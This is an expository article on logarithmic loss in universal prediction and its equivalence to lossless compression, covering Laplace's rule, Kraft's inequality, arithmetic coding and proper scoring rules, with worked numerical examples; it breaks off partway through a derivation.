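# Logarithmic loss in universal prediction and its link to data compression

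## What are logarithmic loss and universal prediction?

Logarithmic loss scores a probability forecast by the probability $q$ it gave to the outcome that occurred. The loss is $-\log q$, which is zero when $q = 1$, grows as $q$ falls, and is infinite when $q = 0$. Information theorists also call it self-information loss. It is the central loss function in universal prediction, the study of forecasters who do not know what process produces their data but still do nearly as well, in the long run, as if they had known. *Universal Prediction* (Merhav and Feder, 1998) surveys the field, focusing on its link to universal coding, the design of compression methods that work without advance knowledge of the data's statistics.

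### The prediction game

Symbols from a finite alphabet arrive one at a time. They may be letters of a text, tosses of a coin, or wet and dry days. Before symbol number $t$ arrives, the forecaster has seen $x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}$, and she states a probability for every possible next symbol, with the probabilities adding up to one. Then $x_t$ appears and she pays

$$-\log_2 q(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

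A probability assignment is a rule that gives probabilities for the next outcome after every possible past. It carries more information than a bare guess. A forecaster who predicts a 70% chance of rain also indicates how far to trust the prediction, and logarithmic loss takes this into account.

With logarithms to base 2 the unit of loss is the bit. With natural logarithms it is the nat, about 1.443 bits.

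| Probability given to the outcome that occurred | Charge in bits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.0145 |
| 1/2 | 1 |
| 1/8 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 6.64 |
| 0 | infinite |

Each halving of the probability given to the actual outcome adds one bit to the loss. Moving from 1/2 to 0.99 on a coin toss saves a little under one bit if the forecaster is right and adds 5.64 bits if she is wrong. If she gives probability zero to an outcome that then occurs, her total loss is infinite, whatever happens on the other rounds. This rules out some natural methods, such as forecasting with the frequencies seen so far, which gives tails probability zero after five heads in a row. Laplace's rule, an old remedy, adds one to each count before taking the frequency, so that after $h$ heads in $t$ tosses the probability of heads on the next toss is $(h+1)/(t+2)$. The forecast then starts at 1/2 and never reaches 0 or 1.

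### One sequence, one probability

The forecaster's total loss is a sum of logarithms, and a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product. By the chain rule of probability, the product of the step-by-step forecasts is the probability that her rule gives to the whole sequence, $Q(x_1,\dots,x_n)$. Hence

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} -\log_2 q(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}) \;=\; -\log_2 \prod_{t=1}^{n} q(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}) \;=\; -\log_2 Q(x_1,\dots,x_n).$$

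Suppose a coin lands heads, heads, tails, heads. Laplace's rule gives these outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 1/4 and 3/5 in turn, so the logarithmic losses are 1, 0.585, 2 and 0.737 bits, which add up to 4.32 bits. The product of the four probabilities is 1/20, and $-\log_2(1/20)$ is also 4.32.

The identity also runs backwards. Anyone who starts with probabilities for whole sequences can recover a forecast for each step by division:

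$$q(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}) = \frac{Q(x_1,\dots,x_t)}{Q(x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}.$$

The only requirement is that the probabilities of all one-symbol extensions of a string add up to the probability of the string itself. Forecasting symbol by symbol is therefore the same task as assigning one probability to the whole sequence, and the total loss on a sequence is low exactly when its probability is high. For this reason, much of the theory deals only with how to choose $Q$ and not with the individual rounds.

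### Entropy and divergence

Suppose first that the forecaster knows the source, meaning the probability law $p$ that generates the symbols. Under logarithmic loss her best policy is to state $p$ itself. Her expected loss is then the entropy of the source,

$$H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.469 bits per toss, which is the average of a 0.152-bit loss on each head and a 3.32-bit loss on each tail. Even a predictor that knows these probabilities has this average loss, because the tosses are random.

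If she forecasts with $q$ while the source is $p$, she pays extra. The expected extra loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

which is never negative and is zero only when $q$ equals $p$. Someone who calls the 0.9 coin fair pays 1 bit per toss instead of 0.469, a divergence of 0.531 bits. The opposite mistake costs more. Calling a fair coin a 0.9 coin brings an expected loss of 1.737 bits, 0.737 above the entropy.

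While a forecaster is still learning $p$, each of her forecasts has an entropy, which is the loss she would expect if that forecast were true. The running average of these entropies estimates the source's entropy, as does the running average of her actual losses. *Predictive Self-Entropy in Dirichlet Universal Coding* (Schürmann, 2026) compares the two for Laplace's rule and related rules that add some positive constant to each count. It proves that when the symbols are independent draws from a non-uniform source, both averages converge to the source's entropy, but the average of the forecast entropies has, in the limit, twice the mean squared error. A forecast's entropy does not depend on the next symbol, but an early symbol affects every later forecast, so its chance fluctuations enter the average repeatedly.

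### An unknown source

Universal prediction begins where the forecaster does not know $p$. Merhav and Feder divide the subject into two settings. In the probabilistic setting a source does generate the data, and the forecaster knows only that it belongs to some class $\{P_\theta\}$, such as all coins of fixed but unknown bias. Her $Q$ may not depend on $\theta$. Its redundancy is the expected extra loss over that of the true source, which is to say the divergence between the two over the whole sequence:

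$$D(P_\theta\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{x_1,\dots,x_n} P_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_n)\,\log_2\frac{P_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_n)}{Q(x_1,\dots,x_n)}.$$

For 100 tosses of the 0.9 coin, the entropy is 46.9 bits. Laplace's rule, which requires no prior knowledge of the bias, has an expected loss of about 49.9 bits, so its redundancy is about 3 bits, or 0.03 bits per toss. A forecaster who always predicts heads with probability 1/2 has a redundancy of 53.1 bits on the same coin. On a fair coin her redundancy is zero, and Laplace's rule does slightly worse. No single $Q$ can match every source in the class, so the aim is to find one that stays close to all of them.

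A predictor is universal for the class if its redundancy per symbol goes to zero for every source in the class as the sequence grows. The lecture notes *Universal RoShamBo Machine via Universal Probability* (Ryu, 2025) use a stricter definition, in which the redundancy must grow more slowly than the sequence length $n$ even for the worst source in the class at each length. The two definitions differ for very rich classes, where the redundancy per symbol may go to zero for every source, but with no common limit on how long it takes to become small.

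### An arbitrary sequence

In the deterministic setting there is no source. The sequence is simply whatever it is, perhaps the work of an opponent, and so there is no entropy to aim for. The forecaster measures herself instead against a comparison class, a set of rival predictors, often called experts. Her regret is her total loss minus that of the best member of the class on the same sequence,

$$\log_2\frac{\max_\theta P_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_n)}{Q(x_1,\dots,x_n)}.$$

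The best member of the class is chosen in hindsight, while the forecaster must state a forecast before each symbol. Suppose the class contains every predictor that assigns one fixed probability to heads throughout. On the sequence heads, heads, tails, heads, the best of them assigns 3/4 and loses 3.25 bits. Laplace's rule loses 4.32 bits, so its regret is 1.08 bits. Over 100 tosses, its regret is highest when the sequence is all heads or all tails. The best fixed predictor then loses nothing and Laplace's rule loses 6.66 bits, which is still a regret of less than 0.07 bits per toss. Laplace's rule is not in this class, since its forecast changes from toss to toss, but a universal predictor need not belong to the class it competes with.

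The class of competing predictors has to be limited for regret to be a useful target. For every sequence, some predictor assigns probability one to each symbol in turn and so has zero loss. If all predictors are allowed, regret is therefore just the forecaster's own loss. There are $2^n$ binary sequences of length $n$ and her probabilities for them add up to one, so at least one sequence gets probability $2^{-n}$ or less, which gives her a loss of $n$ bits or more. Her worst-case regret is then at least one bit per symbol, and she can achieve exactly that without learning anything by always assigning probability 1/2 to each symbol. Merhav and Feder explain that picking the perfect predictor out of an unlimited class takes as much information as the sequence itself contains. They also point out that limits on memory and computing power make a restricted class realistic, such as the predictors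 that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can implement.

The probabilistic setting thus restricts the data and leaves the predictors free, and the deterministic setting does the reverse. In practice, the same families appear in both. Fixed-probability predictors are optimal for coin flips, and predictors that use only the last $k$ symbols are optimal for Markov sources of order $k$, where the next symbol depends only on those $k$. A guarantee for arbitrary sequences is stronger than one for probabilistic sources. On any sequence, the best predictor in the class does at least as well as the true source, so a regret bound that holds for every sequence also bounds the redundancy for every source in the class, but a redundancy bound for every source does not in general bound the regret on every sequence.

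*Leave-One-Out Learning with Log-Loss* (Fogel and Feder, 2025) lists a third, intermediate setting, in which the source generating the data may lie outside the class and the forecaster tries to match the class member that best approximates it. Terms also differ between authors. *Online Prediction of Stochastic Sequences with High Probability Regret Bounds* (Frey, Manton and Zhu, 2026) uses "regret" for the gap to a forecaster who knows the source. Under logarithmic loss, the expected value of that gap is the redundancy.

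### Origins

The link between prediction and entropy goes back to Claude Shannon, whose 1951 paper *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* reported experiments in which a person guessed an unfamiliar text letter by letter. In one passage, the subject guessed 89 of 129 characters correctly, counting spaces. Shannon observed that a record showing the correct letter only where the subject guessed wrong contains the whole text, because an identical twin of the subject could make the same guesses and restore the missing letters. His subjects ranked letters and did not state probabilities, but he could bound the entropy of English from the number of guesses they needed. With 100 letters of context, he estimated it at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, compared with 4.76 bits if all 27 characters (26 letters and the space) were equally likely. He warned that the samples were small.

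John Kelly found the same quantities in gambling in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), also published in the Bell System's technical journal. He imagined a bettor who receives results over a noisy wire before the bookmaker does. If the wire is right nine times in ten and bets pay even money, staking everything each time maximises the expected fortune but leads to ruin with probability one. Capital grows fastest in the long run if the bettor puts 90% on the outcome the wire reports and 10% on the other. It then grows by a factor of about $2^{0.531}$ per bet. The exponent is the divergence found above for someone who takes a 0.9 coin to be fair, as the bookmaker in effect does by offering even money.

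Coding theorists asked how to proceed when the probabilities are unknown and must be learned along the way, a question neither Shannon nor Kelly had addressed. Davisson (1973), in *Universal noiseless coding*, studied codes for sources with unknown parameters and judged them by their redundancy over the entropy. Jorma Rissanen, partly with Glen Langdon, then helped establish that universal coding and universal prediction are closely related, and proved a lower bound on redundancy that holds for most sources in a smooth class.

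Jacob Ziv and Abraham Lempel analysed compression without assuming a probabilistic source. *A Universal Algorithm for Sequential Data Compression* (Ziv and Lempel, 1977) described a method that replaces each stretch of data with a pointer to an earlier copy of it. *Compression of individual sequences via variable-rate coding* (Ziv and Lempel, 1978) defined the compressibility of a single infinite sequence as the best ratio that any finite-state encoder can attain on it. These encoders are an early example of a limited comparison class.

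### Why this loss

Much of the theory uses logarithmic loss for three reasons. First, the loss is a code length. Arithmetic coding can use a forecaster's probabilities to compress the data losslessly into a file whose size is her total loss in bits, apart from a negligible rounding difference. Second, several losses reward a forecaster for stating her true beliefs, but when there are three or more possible outcomes, logarithmic loss is the only one, up to scale and an added constant, that also depends only on the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred. Third, the loss is exponentially concave. If $f$ is the loss in nats, then $e^{-f}$ is the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome, which is a linear and therefore concave function of her forecast. She can therefore average the forecasts of many experts and keep her total loss within a small, fixed amount of the best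 expert's, without knowing in advance which expert is best.

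## Why is a probability forecast equivalent to a lossless code?

A lossless code gives every possible sequence its own string of bits, called a codeword, from which a decoder can recover the sequence exactly. A good code gives short codewords to likely sequences, much as a good forecaster gives them high probabilities. The two tasks are the same up to rounding, because every code yields a probability assignment whose logarithmic loss on each sequence is at most the length of its codeword, and every probability assignment yields a code whose codeword for each sequence is less than 2 bits longer than the loss.

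### Kraft's inequality

A decoder has to know where each codeword ends, because other data usually follow it. In a prefix code this is possible because no codeword is the beginning of another. Peter Grünwald's *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* (2004) gives the example of the codewords 0, 10 and 11 for the symbols a, b and c. If the codeword for c were 01 instead, it would begin with the codeword for a, and a decoder that received 010 could not tell "ab" from "ca".

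Short codewords are scarce. Once a has the codeword 0, no other codeword can begin with 0, which rules out half of all bit strings. Leon Kraft worked out the exact limit in his 1949 master's thesis. A prefix code with codeword lengths $l_1, l_2, \dots$ exists if and only if

$$\sum_i 2^{-l_i} \le 1.$$

*Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) gives a short proof that the sum of $2^{-l}$ over the codeword lengths $l$ of a prefix code is at most 1. The proof treats each codeword as the beginning of a binary fraction. The codeword 10, for example, corresponds to the fractions that begin 0.10, which fill the interval from 1/2 to 3/4. A codeword of length $l$ corresponds to an interval of width $2^{-l}$, and two of these intervals overlap only if one codeword is the beginning of the other. This never happens in a prefix code, so the intervals are disjoint and their widths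 add up to at most 1.

For the converse, we take any lengths that satisfy the inequality and sort them from shortest to longest. Starting at the left end of the unit interval, we cut adjacent pieces of widths $2^{-l_1}, 2^{-l_2}, \dots$, which all fit because the widths sum to at most 1. Each piece starts at a multiple of its own width, because all widths are powers of 1/2 and every earlier piece is at least as wide. The $i$-th piece is therefore the interval of some bit string of length $l_i$, and we use these strings as the codewords.

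Codes outside this family can't achieve shorter codeword lengths, because the same inequality holds for every code whose messages a decoder can split into codewords in only one way. Brockway McMillan proved this in 1956, and Jack Karush later gave a short proof. Let $S$ be the sum of $2^{-l_i}$ over finitely many codewords, and expand $S^m$. Each message of $m$ codewords contributes one term, $2^{-L}$, where $L$ is the message's total length in bits. Different messages are different bit strings, so at most $2^L$ of them have length $L$, and the terms for each length add up to at most 1. Since $L$ is at most $m$ times the length of the longest codeword, $S^m$ grows at most linearly in $m$. If $S$ were above 1, $S^m would grow exponentially, so $S$ is at most 1.

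### From a code to probabilities

Let $L(x)$ be the length of the codeword for the sequence $x$, and define

$$Q(x) = 2^{-L(x)}.$$

The numbers $Q(x) = 2^{-L(x)}$ add up to at most 1 by Kraft's inequality, so they can serve as probabilities, and the logarithmic loss of $Q$ on $x$ is exactly $L(x)$. An 8-bit compressed file corresponds to a probability of 1/256. If the sum $S$ is below 1, dividing every $Q(x)$ by $S$ raises every probability by the same factor and lowers every loss by the same amount.

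*Large-scale network motif analysis using compression* (2017) describes these probabilities as how often each sequence appears when someone feeds random bits to the decoder until it produces an output. A sequence with a 3-bit codeword appears when the first three bits match that codeword, which happens one time in eight.

Every lossless compressor therefore defines a probability forecast, even if its designer never thought about probabilities. Someone can use the code without believing that $Q$ generated the data. Grünwald stresses that the data may not come from any probability distribution at all.

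Because probabilities must add up to 1, a code that shortens some files has to lengthen others. Mahoney (2010) makes the same point in *Data Compression Explained* by counting strings, fewer than 0.4% of which can shrink by one byte. He adds that no file has to grow by more than one bit, because a compressor can start each file with a flag that shows whether the rest is compressed or copied unchanged. This one-bit flag halves the probability that the code assigns to each sequence.

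### From probabilities to a code

Now start with probabilities $p(x)$ and set

$$L(x) = \lceil -\log_2 p(x) \rceil,$$

the ideal code length rounded up to a whole number. Then $2^{-L(x)} \le p(x)$, so the sum of $2^{-L(x)}$ is at most 1, and Kraft's inequality supplies a prefix code with these lengths. This is the Shannon code. It exceeds the ideal length by less than one bit on every $x$.

Take three symbols with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

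| Symbol | Probability | Ideal length in bits | Shannon code | Best code for single symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.7 | 0.515 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0.2 | 2.322 | 100 | 10 |
| c | 0.1 | 3.322 | 1010 | 11 |

The entropy is 1.157 bits per symbol. The Shannon code averages 1.7 bits, and the code in the last column averages 1.3. The latter comes from David Huffman's method, which finds the best code for any list of probabilities.

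No code can have an average below the entropy. To see why, write $S$ for the sum of $2^{-L(x)}$ and $Q(x)$ for $2^{-L(x)}/S$. Substituting these into the definition of the Kullback-Leibler divergence gives

$$\sum_x p(x)L(x) - H(p) = D(p\,\|\,Q) + \log_2\frac{1}{S}.$$

The divergence is never negative, and neither is the last term, because $S$ is at most 1. The average length is therefore at least the entropy, and equals it only when every length is exactly $-\log_2 p(x)$. This source coding bound goes back to Shannon. The equation also splits the excess length into two parts. The Shannon code above is 0.543 bits over the entropy, of which 0.541 come from bit strings it leaves unused and only 0.003 from a mismatch between $Q$ and $p$. Huffman's code leaves no strings unused, so its whole excess of 0.143 bits is divergence.

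The bound applies to the average code length. A code can do much better on a particular sequence, and Grünwald notes that anyone who has already seen the data can design a code that assigns it the codeword 1. A code chosen in advance rarely beats the ideal length by much. If it does so by $k$ bits or more on $x$, then $p(x) \le 2^{-k}\,2^{-L(x)}$, and by Kraft's inequality all such sequences together have probability at most $2^{-k}$. The chance of beating the ideal length by 20 bits or more is therefore less than one in a million, however long the sequence.

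### The waste in coding symbol by symbol

Rounding up adds less than one bit to each codeword, so the total added length depends on how much data each codeword covers. A compressor that encodes one symbol at a time can waste almost a bit on every symbol. It wastes nothing only if all the probabilities are powers of 1/2.

*Arithmetic Coding for Data Compression* (Witten, Neal and Cleary, 1987) points out that symbol-by-symbol coding is most wasteful when one symbol has a probability close to one. Good forecasters often assign such probabilities, so this kind of coding loses more of the benefit as forecasts improve. A symbol forecast at 0.99 has a loss of 0.0145 bits but takes up at least one bit of the file.

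Coding longer blocks spreads the rounding over more symbols. For the 0.9 coin, whose entropy is 0.469 bits per toss, a code for single tosses needs at least one bit per toss. In the course notes *Arithmetic coding* from the Stanford Data Compression Class, Huffman codes average 0.65 bits per toss for pairs, 0.53 for triples and 0.48 for blocks of five. But the table of codewords grows exponentially with block length. Five tosses need 32 codewords, and five bytes of text need more than a trillion.

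### Arithmetic coding

Arithmetic coding treats the whole sequence as one block and computes its codeword without listing the codewords for other sequences. Witten and colleagues trace the idea to Peter Elias in the early 1960s and the first practical versions to Rissanen and Richard Pasco in 1976.

The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first symbols in proportion to their forecast probabilities. It keeps the part for the symbol that occurred, divides that part according to the next forecast, and repeats this until the sequence ends. Each step multiplies the width of the interval by the probability of the actual symbol, so the final width is the probability $Q(x)$ of the whole sequence.

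For the string "aab", with the same three probabilities at every step, the interval narrows as follows.

| Symbol read | Its probability | Interval afterwards | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | | [0, 1) | 1 |
| a | 0.7 | [0, 0.7) | 0.7 |
| a | 0.7 | [0, 0.49) | 0.49 |
| b | 0.2 | [0.343, 0.441) | 0.098 |

The string has probability 0.098, so its ideal code length is 3.35 bits. To identify the interval, the encoder writes a code chosen so that all binary fractions beginning with those bits fall inside it. The code 0110 works, because the fractions that begin 0.0110 run from 0.375 to 0.4375. Three bits are too few, because a three-bit code covers a width of 0.125, which is wider than the interval.

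A general rule keeps the overhead under 2 bits. Let $w$ be the width of the final interval. The codeword is the first $l = \lceil -\log_2 w \rceil + 1$ binary digits of the interval's midpoint, so $2^{-l}$ is at most $w/2$. Dropping the remaining digits lowers the number by less than $w/2$, so it stays inside the interval. Any digits that follow the codeword can raise the number to at most $2^{-l}$ above the midpoint, which cannot pass the upper end. The codeword's own interval therefore lies within the sequence's interval. Different sequences of the same length have disjoint intervals, so the codewords form a prefix code. For "aab" this rule gives 01100, one bit longer than necessary.

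A Shannon code for whole sequences has an overhead of less than one bit, but the construction above first sorts all the sequences by codeword length. Arithmetic coding leaves them in alphabetical order. This can add one more bit of overhead, but it lets the encoder find a sequence's place using only the forecasts along its path.

Arithmetic coding saves nothing over Huffman's code on the three-symbol string "aab", since both use 4 bits. On 1,000 symbols from this source, arithmetic coding averages less than 1,159 bits, while Huffman's code averages 1,300.

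### How the decoder runs the same forecaster

The decoder reads 0110 as the number 0.375 and makes the same forecasts as the encoder. The first forecast assigns the interval [0, 0.7) to "a". This interval contains 0.375, so the first symbol is "a". The second forecast divides [0, 0.7), and 0.375 lies in the part for "a", [0, 0.49). The third forecast divides [0, 0.49), and 0.375 lies in the part for "b", [0.343, 0.441), so the string is "aab".

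This procedure also works when the forecasts change from symbol to symbol. Before decoding each symbol, the decoder has the same past symbols that the encoder had, so the same rule gives the same forecast. In the earlier example, Laplace's rule gave the tosses heads, heads, tails, heads a probability of 1/20 and a loss of 4.32 bits. If heads takes the lower part of the interval at each step, the final interval is [0.25, 0.30) and the codeword is 01000. The file contains no estimate of the coin's bias, because the decoder estimates it from the tosses already decoded.

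The encoder and decoder must use exactly the same probabilities. If a rounding difference shifts a boundary past the encoded number, the decoder picks a wrong symbol and bases every later forecast on the wrong history. Witten and colleagues therefore used integer arithmetic and stored probabilities as counts. Their encoder sends each leading bit as soon as both ends of the interval share it, then rescales the interval, so it never has to store a very long fraction. They also kept every count above zero, because a symbol with probability zero gets an interval of zero width. The encoder would have no codeword for that symbol, and the forecaster's loss would be infinite if it occurred.

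The encoder must also indicate where the message ends, because the number 0 could stand for "a", "aa" or any longer run of "a"s. It can record the message length at the start of the file or add an end symbol to the alphabet. An end symbol with probability 0.001 at every step adds about 11 bits to a message of 1,000 symbols, nearly all of them to encode the end symbol itself.

### Loss as file size

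Under the midpoint rule, a forecaster with total loss $\ell$ on a sequence produces a file of exactly $\lceil \ell \rceil + 1$ bits, not counting the bits that record the sequence's length. If two forecasters compress the same sequence, their file sizes differ by the same amount as their total losses, to within one bit. Redundancy is the expected number of extra bits compared with the file of someone who knows the source, and regret is the number of extra bits compared with the shortest file that any member of the comparison class could produce.

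For 100 coin tosses, the regret of Laplace's rule against the best fixed probability is at most 6.66 bits, so its file is at most 7 bits longer than the one made with that probability. The shorter file can't be decoded without knowing which fixed probability turned out best. A compressor could first send the number of heads, which determines that probability. There are 101 possible counts, so sending one takes $\log_2 101$ bits, which is also 6.66.

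Mahoney describes every compressor as a model, which estimates probabilities, and a coder, which uses them to encode the data as bits. Coders can already get within 2 bits per file of the optimal length for those probabilities, so almost any further reduction in size has to come from better forecasts.

### From a code back to forecasts when computing power is limited

Everything so far ignores computing time. Going from forecasts to a code, this does little harm, because arithmetic coding adds only a modest amount of work for each symbol. The other direction is harder. A compressor for sequences of $n$ symbols gives a length to each complete sequence, but a forecaster needs a probability for the next symbol. To get it, she has to add up the probabilities of all the ways the sequence could continue:

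$$q(a \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}) = \frac{\sum_{z} 2^{-L(x_1\dots x_{t-1}\,a\,z)}}{\sum_{b}\sum_{z} 2^{-L(x_1\dots x_{t-1}\,b\,z)}}.$$

Here $b$ ranges over the possible next symbols and $z$ over every sequence that could follow. For the first of 100 coin tosses, the denominator has $2^{100}$ terms.

One way to turn a compressor into a forecaster is to compress the past with each candidate symbol added and compare the resulting file lengths. This works for any compressor, but codeword lengths are whole numbers, so the candidates' weights are powers of two. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, consider a source that produces 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4. The ratio of the two forecasts can be 1 or 2 but not the correct 1.5. The closest available forecast for 0 is 2/3, which adds 0.014 bits of loss per symbol, or 14,000 bits over a million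 symbols, although the compressor itself may have lost only a bit or two to rounding on the whole file.

Mazor and colleagues found that the difficulty disappears if the code is monotone, or order-preserving, which means that one string comes before another in dictionary order exactly when its codeword does. For example, the code 0, 10, 11 for a, b, c is order-preserving, but it would not be if the codewords of a and c were swapped. Arithmetic coding is order-preserving because it arranges its intervals alphabetically.

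The theorem is about efficient algorithms, meaning those whose running time is at most polynomial in the size of the problem. The data are strings from some distribution, with lengths and alphabet sizes that also grow at most polynomially. If an efficient next-symbol predictor has an expected total loss within $\delta$ bits of the entropy, then there is an efficient order-preserving prefix code whose expected length is within $\delta + 2$ bits of the entropy. Conversely, an efficient order-preserving prefix code whose expected length is within $\delta$ bits of the entropy yields an efficient predictor whose expected total loss is also within $\delta$ bits. The extra 2 bits are for the whole string and do not grow with its length.

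Arithmetic coding proves the first half. The proof of the second half again feeds random bits to a decoder. The number of bits is fixed and at least the length of the longest codeword. If the bits begin with a codeword, the decoder outputs the string it encodes. Otherwise, it outputs the last string whose codeword comes before the bits in dictionary order, or the first string if there is none. Each string $x$ then appears with probability at least $2^{-L(x)}$, so a predictor based on these probabilities has a loss of at most $L(x)$.

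The order makes the probabilities easy to compute. All strings that begin with a given past are next to each other in the dictionary, so the random bit strings that produce them also form one unbroken block. Two binary searches, which halve the range of candidates at each step, find the ends of the block. The size of the block then gives the probability of that past without a sum over exponentially many terms, and dividing two such probabilities gives the forecast for the next symbol.

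Mazor and colleagues proved that, for efficient algorithms, the order-preserving condition is necessary if and only if infinitely-often one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert, meaning that, given the output for a random input, no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. An infinitely-often one-way function has to be hard to invert only at infinitely many input lengths, and may be easy to invert at others. Whether either kind exists is an open question. Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist, but a proof would also show that P is not equal to NP.

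One example of a code with no matching predictor uses a pseudorandom generator, which one-way functions make possible. The generator stretches a random seed of $n$ bits into $2n$ bits that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. Each data string consists of the generator's output followed by the seed. The code stores only the seed, so it uses $n$ bits, which is exactly the entropy of the data. The decoder recovers the rest of the string by running the generator again.

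A forecaster who reads from left to right sees the generator's output before the seed. If an efficient predictor gave real outputs much more probability than fair coin tosses would, anyone could tell the two apart by checking for strings with unusually high predicted probability. No such test exists, so she loses about 2 bits for every bit of the seed. For any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, her expected loss exceeds the entropy by at least $(1-\varepsilon)n$ bits at all large $n$, or at infinitely many $n$ if the function is one-way only infinitely often. With a 1,000-bit seed, the compressed file would be 1,000 bits long, but her loss would be nearly 2,000 bits or more. The excess loss comes entirely from the order of the data. If the seed came first, she would lose $n$ bits on it and could then predict the rest with certainty.

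If infinitely-often one-way functions do not exist, any efficient prefix code with an efficient decoder can be turned into an efficient predictor. Mazor and colleagues build this predictor using a 1989 result of Russell Impagliazzo and Michael Luby. Its distribution over whole strings gives every event nearly the same probability as the distribution of a predictor as good as the code. This guarantee is weaker than a bound on logarithmic loss, because a predictor can satisfy it and still give probability zero to a rare string, which makes its expected loss infinite if that string can occur.

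## Why score forecasts with a logarithm rather than another function?

Someone who grades weather forecasters has no file to compress, so the link to code length gives her no reason to use logarithmic loss. Other arguments for it don't involve coding. They are based on honest reporting, limits on what the loss may depend on, the value of extra information, and betting, and each needs an assumption that a critic can reject.

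### Honest forecasts

Suppose a forecaster's loss is $1-q(x)$, where $q(x)$ is the probability she gave to the actual outcome. If she believes that rain has probability 0.7 and states $q$, her expected loss is $0.7(1-q)+0.3q = 0.7-0.4q$. This is smallest at $q=1$, so she does best by pretending to be certain of rain. A proper loss removes this incentive, because a forecaster who believes $p$ minimises her expected loss by stating $p$. The loss is strictly proper if every other forecast gives her a higher expected loss.

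For logarithmic loss, the extra expected loss from stating $q$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Since $\ln t \le t-1$ for every positive $t$,

$$\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} \;\le\; \sum_x p(x)\left(\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}-1\right) \;\le\; 0,$$

where the sums run over the outcomes with $p(x)>0$. The left side is minus the divergence in nats, so the divergence is never negative. It is zero only if $q(x)=p(x)$ throughout, because $\ln t = t-1$ only at $t=1$. Logarithmic loss is therefore strictly proper.

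The two best-known alternatives to logarithmic loss are also proper, meaning that forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting the probabilities they believe. The Brier loss, or squared loss, adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the result, where the actual outcome counts as 1 and every other outcome as 0. The spherical loss divides the probability of the actual outcome by the length of the forecast vector $q$, $\|q\| = \sqrt{\sum_y q(y)^2}$, and subtracts the result from 1.

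| Loss | Charge when $x$ occurs | Expected loss when stating the truth | Extra expected loss from stating $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | $-\log_2 q(x)$ | $H(p)$ | $D(p\,\Vert\,q)$ |
| Brier | $1-2q(x)+\sum_y q(y)^2$ | $1-\sum_y p(y)^2$ | $\sum_y (p(y)-q(y))^2$ |
| Spherical | $1-q(x)/\Vert q\Vert$ | $1-\Vert p\Vert$ | $\Vert p\Vert(1-\cos\theta)$ |

Here $\theta$ is the angle between $p$ and $q$. It is zero only if $p$ and $q$ are proportional, which makes them equal because each sums to one. *Local proper scoring rules of order two* (2011) traces the idea of propriety to the meteorologist Glenn Brier in 1950 and the statistician I. J. Good in 1952, and the word "proper" to Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy in 1968.

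John McCarthy (1956) and Leonard Savage (1971) gave general descriptions of all proper losses. Each one comes from a concave function $G$, whose value $G(p)$ is the expected loss of a forecaster who states the truth. For two outcomes, Painsky and Wornell (2018), in *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss*, write the expected loss from stating $q$ when the true probability is $p$ as

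$$G(q)+(p-q)\,G'(q).$$

This is the height at $p$ of the tangent to $G$ at $q$. A concave curve never rises above its tangents, so no forecast has an expected loss below $G(p)$, and the forecast $q=p$ has an expected loss of exactly $G(p)$. Setting $G$ to the entropy gives logarithmic loss, and setting $G(p)=2p(1-p)$ gives the Brier loss.

*Proper local scoring rules* (2011) explains that any decision problem also produces a proper loss. Suppose carrying an umbrella means a loss of 1 and getting wet means a loss of 4. Someone carries an umbrella if the forecaster's probability of rain, $q$, is above 1/4, and the forecaster's score is the resulting loss. She can't do better than state her true belief, but this loss is not strictly proper, because forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9 get the same score. Different decision problems produce different proper losses, so propriety alone does not favour the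 logarithm.

Propriety also assumes that the forecaster cares only about her expected loss. If her pay depends on her loss and she dislikes risk, she may move her forecast towards equal probabilities. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) cites a calculation for squared scoring in which a forecaster with one kind of risk aversion believes the probability is 0.9 but states about 0.64. Bickel's own comparison used a different model of risk aversion. The distortion was minor in many situations, and logarithmic scoring was the least affected.

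### Charging only for what happened

Under a strictly proper loss, the true forecast has the lowest expected loss. But competing forecasts are usually all imperfect, and *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) points out that two strictly proper losses can then rank them in different orders.

Suppose two students assign probabilities to three exam answers, of which the first is correct. The first student assigns 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the second assigns 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. The first student gave the correct answer more probability, but she has the higher Brier loss, 0.5 against 0.406. The spherical loss also ranks her below the second student. Bickel expects students to find such results unfair. A defender of the Brier loss can reply that the first student gave one wrong answer as much probability as the right one.

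A loss is local if the charge depends only on the probability of the outcome that occurred. Logarithmic loss is local, and with three or more possible outcomes it is the only smooth, strictly proper loss that is, up to scale and an added constant. To see why, let $f(q)$ be the charge for giving probability $q$ to what happened. With three outcomes, the forecaster's expected loss is

$$p_1 f(q_1)+p_2 f(q_2)+p_3 f(1-q_1-q_2).$$

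If the loss is proper, this has its minimum at $q_1=p_1$, $q_2=p_2$, so both derivatives are zero there:

$$p_1f'(p_1)=p_3f'(p_3), \qquad p_2f'(p_2)=p_3f'(p_3).$$

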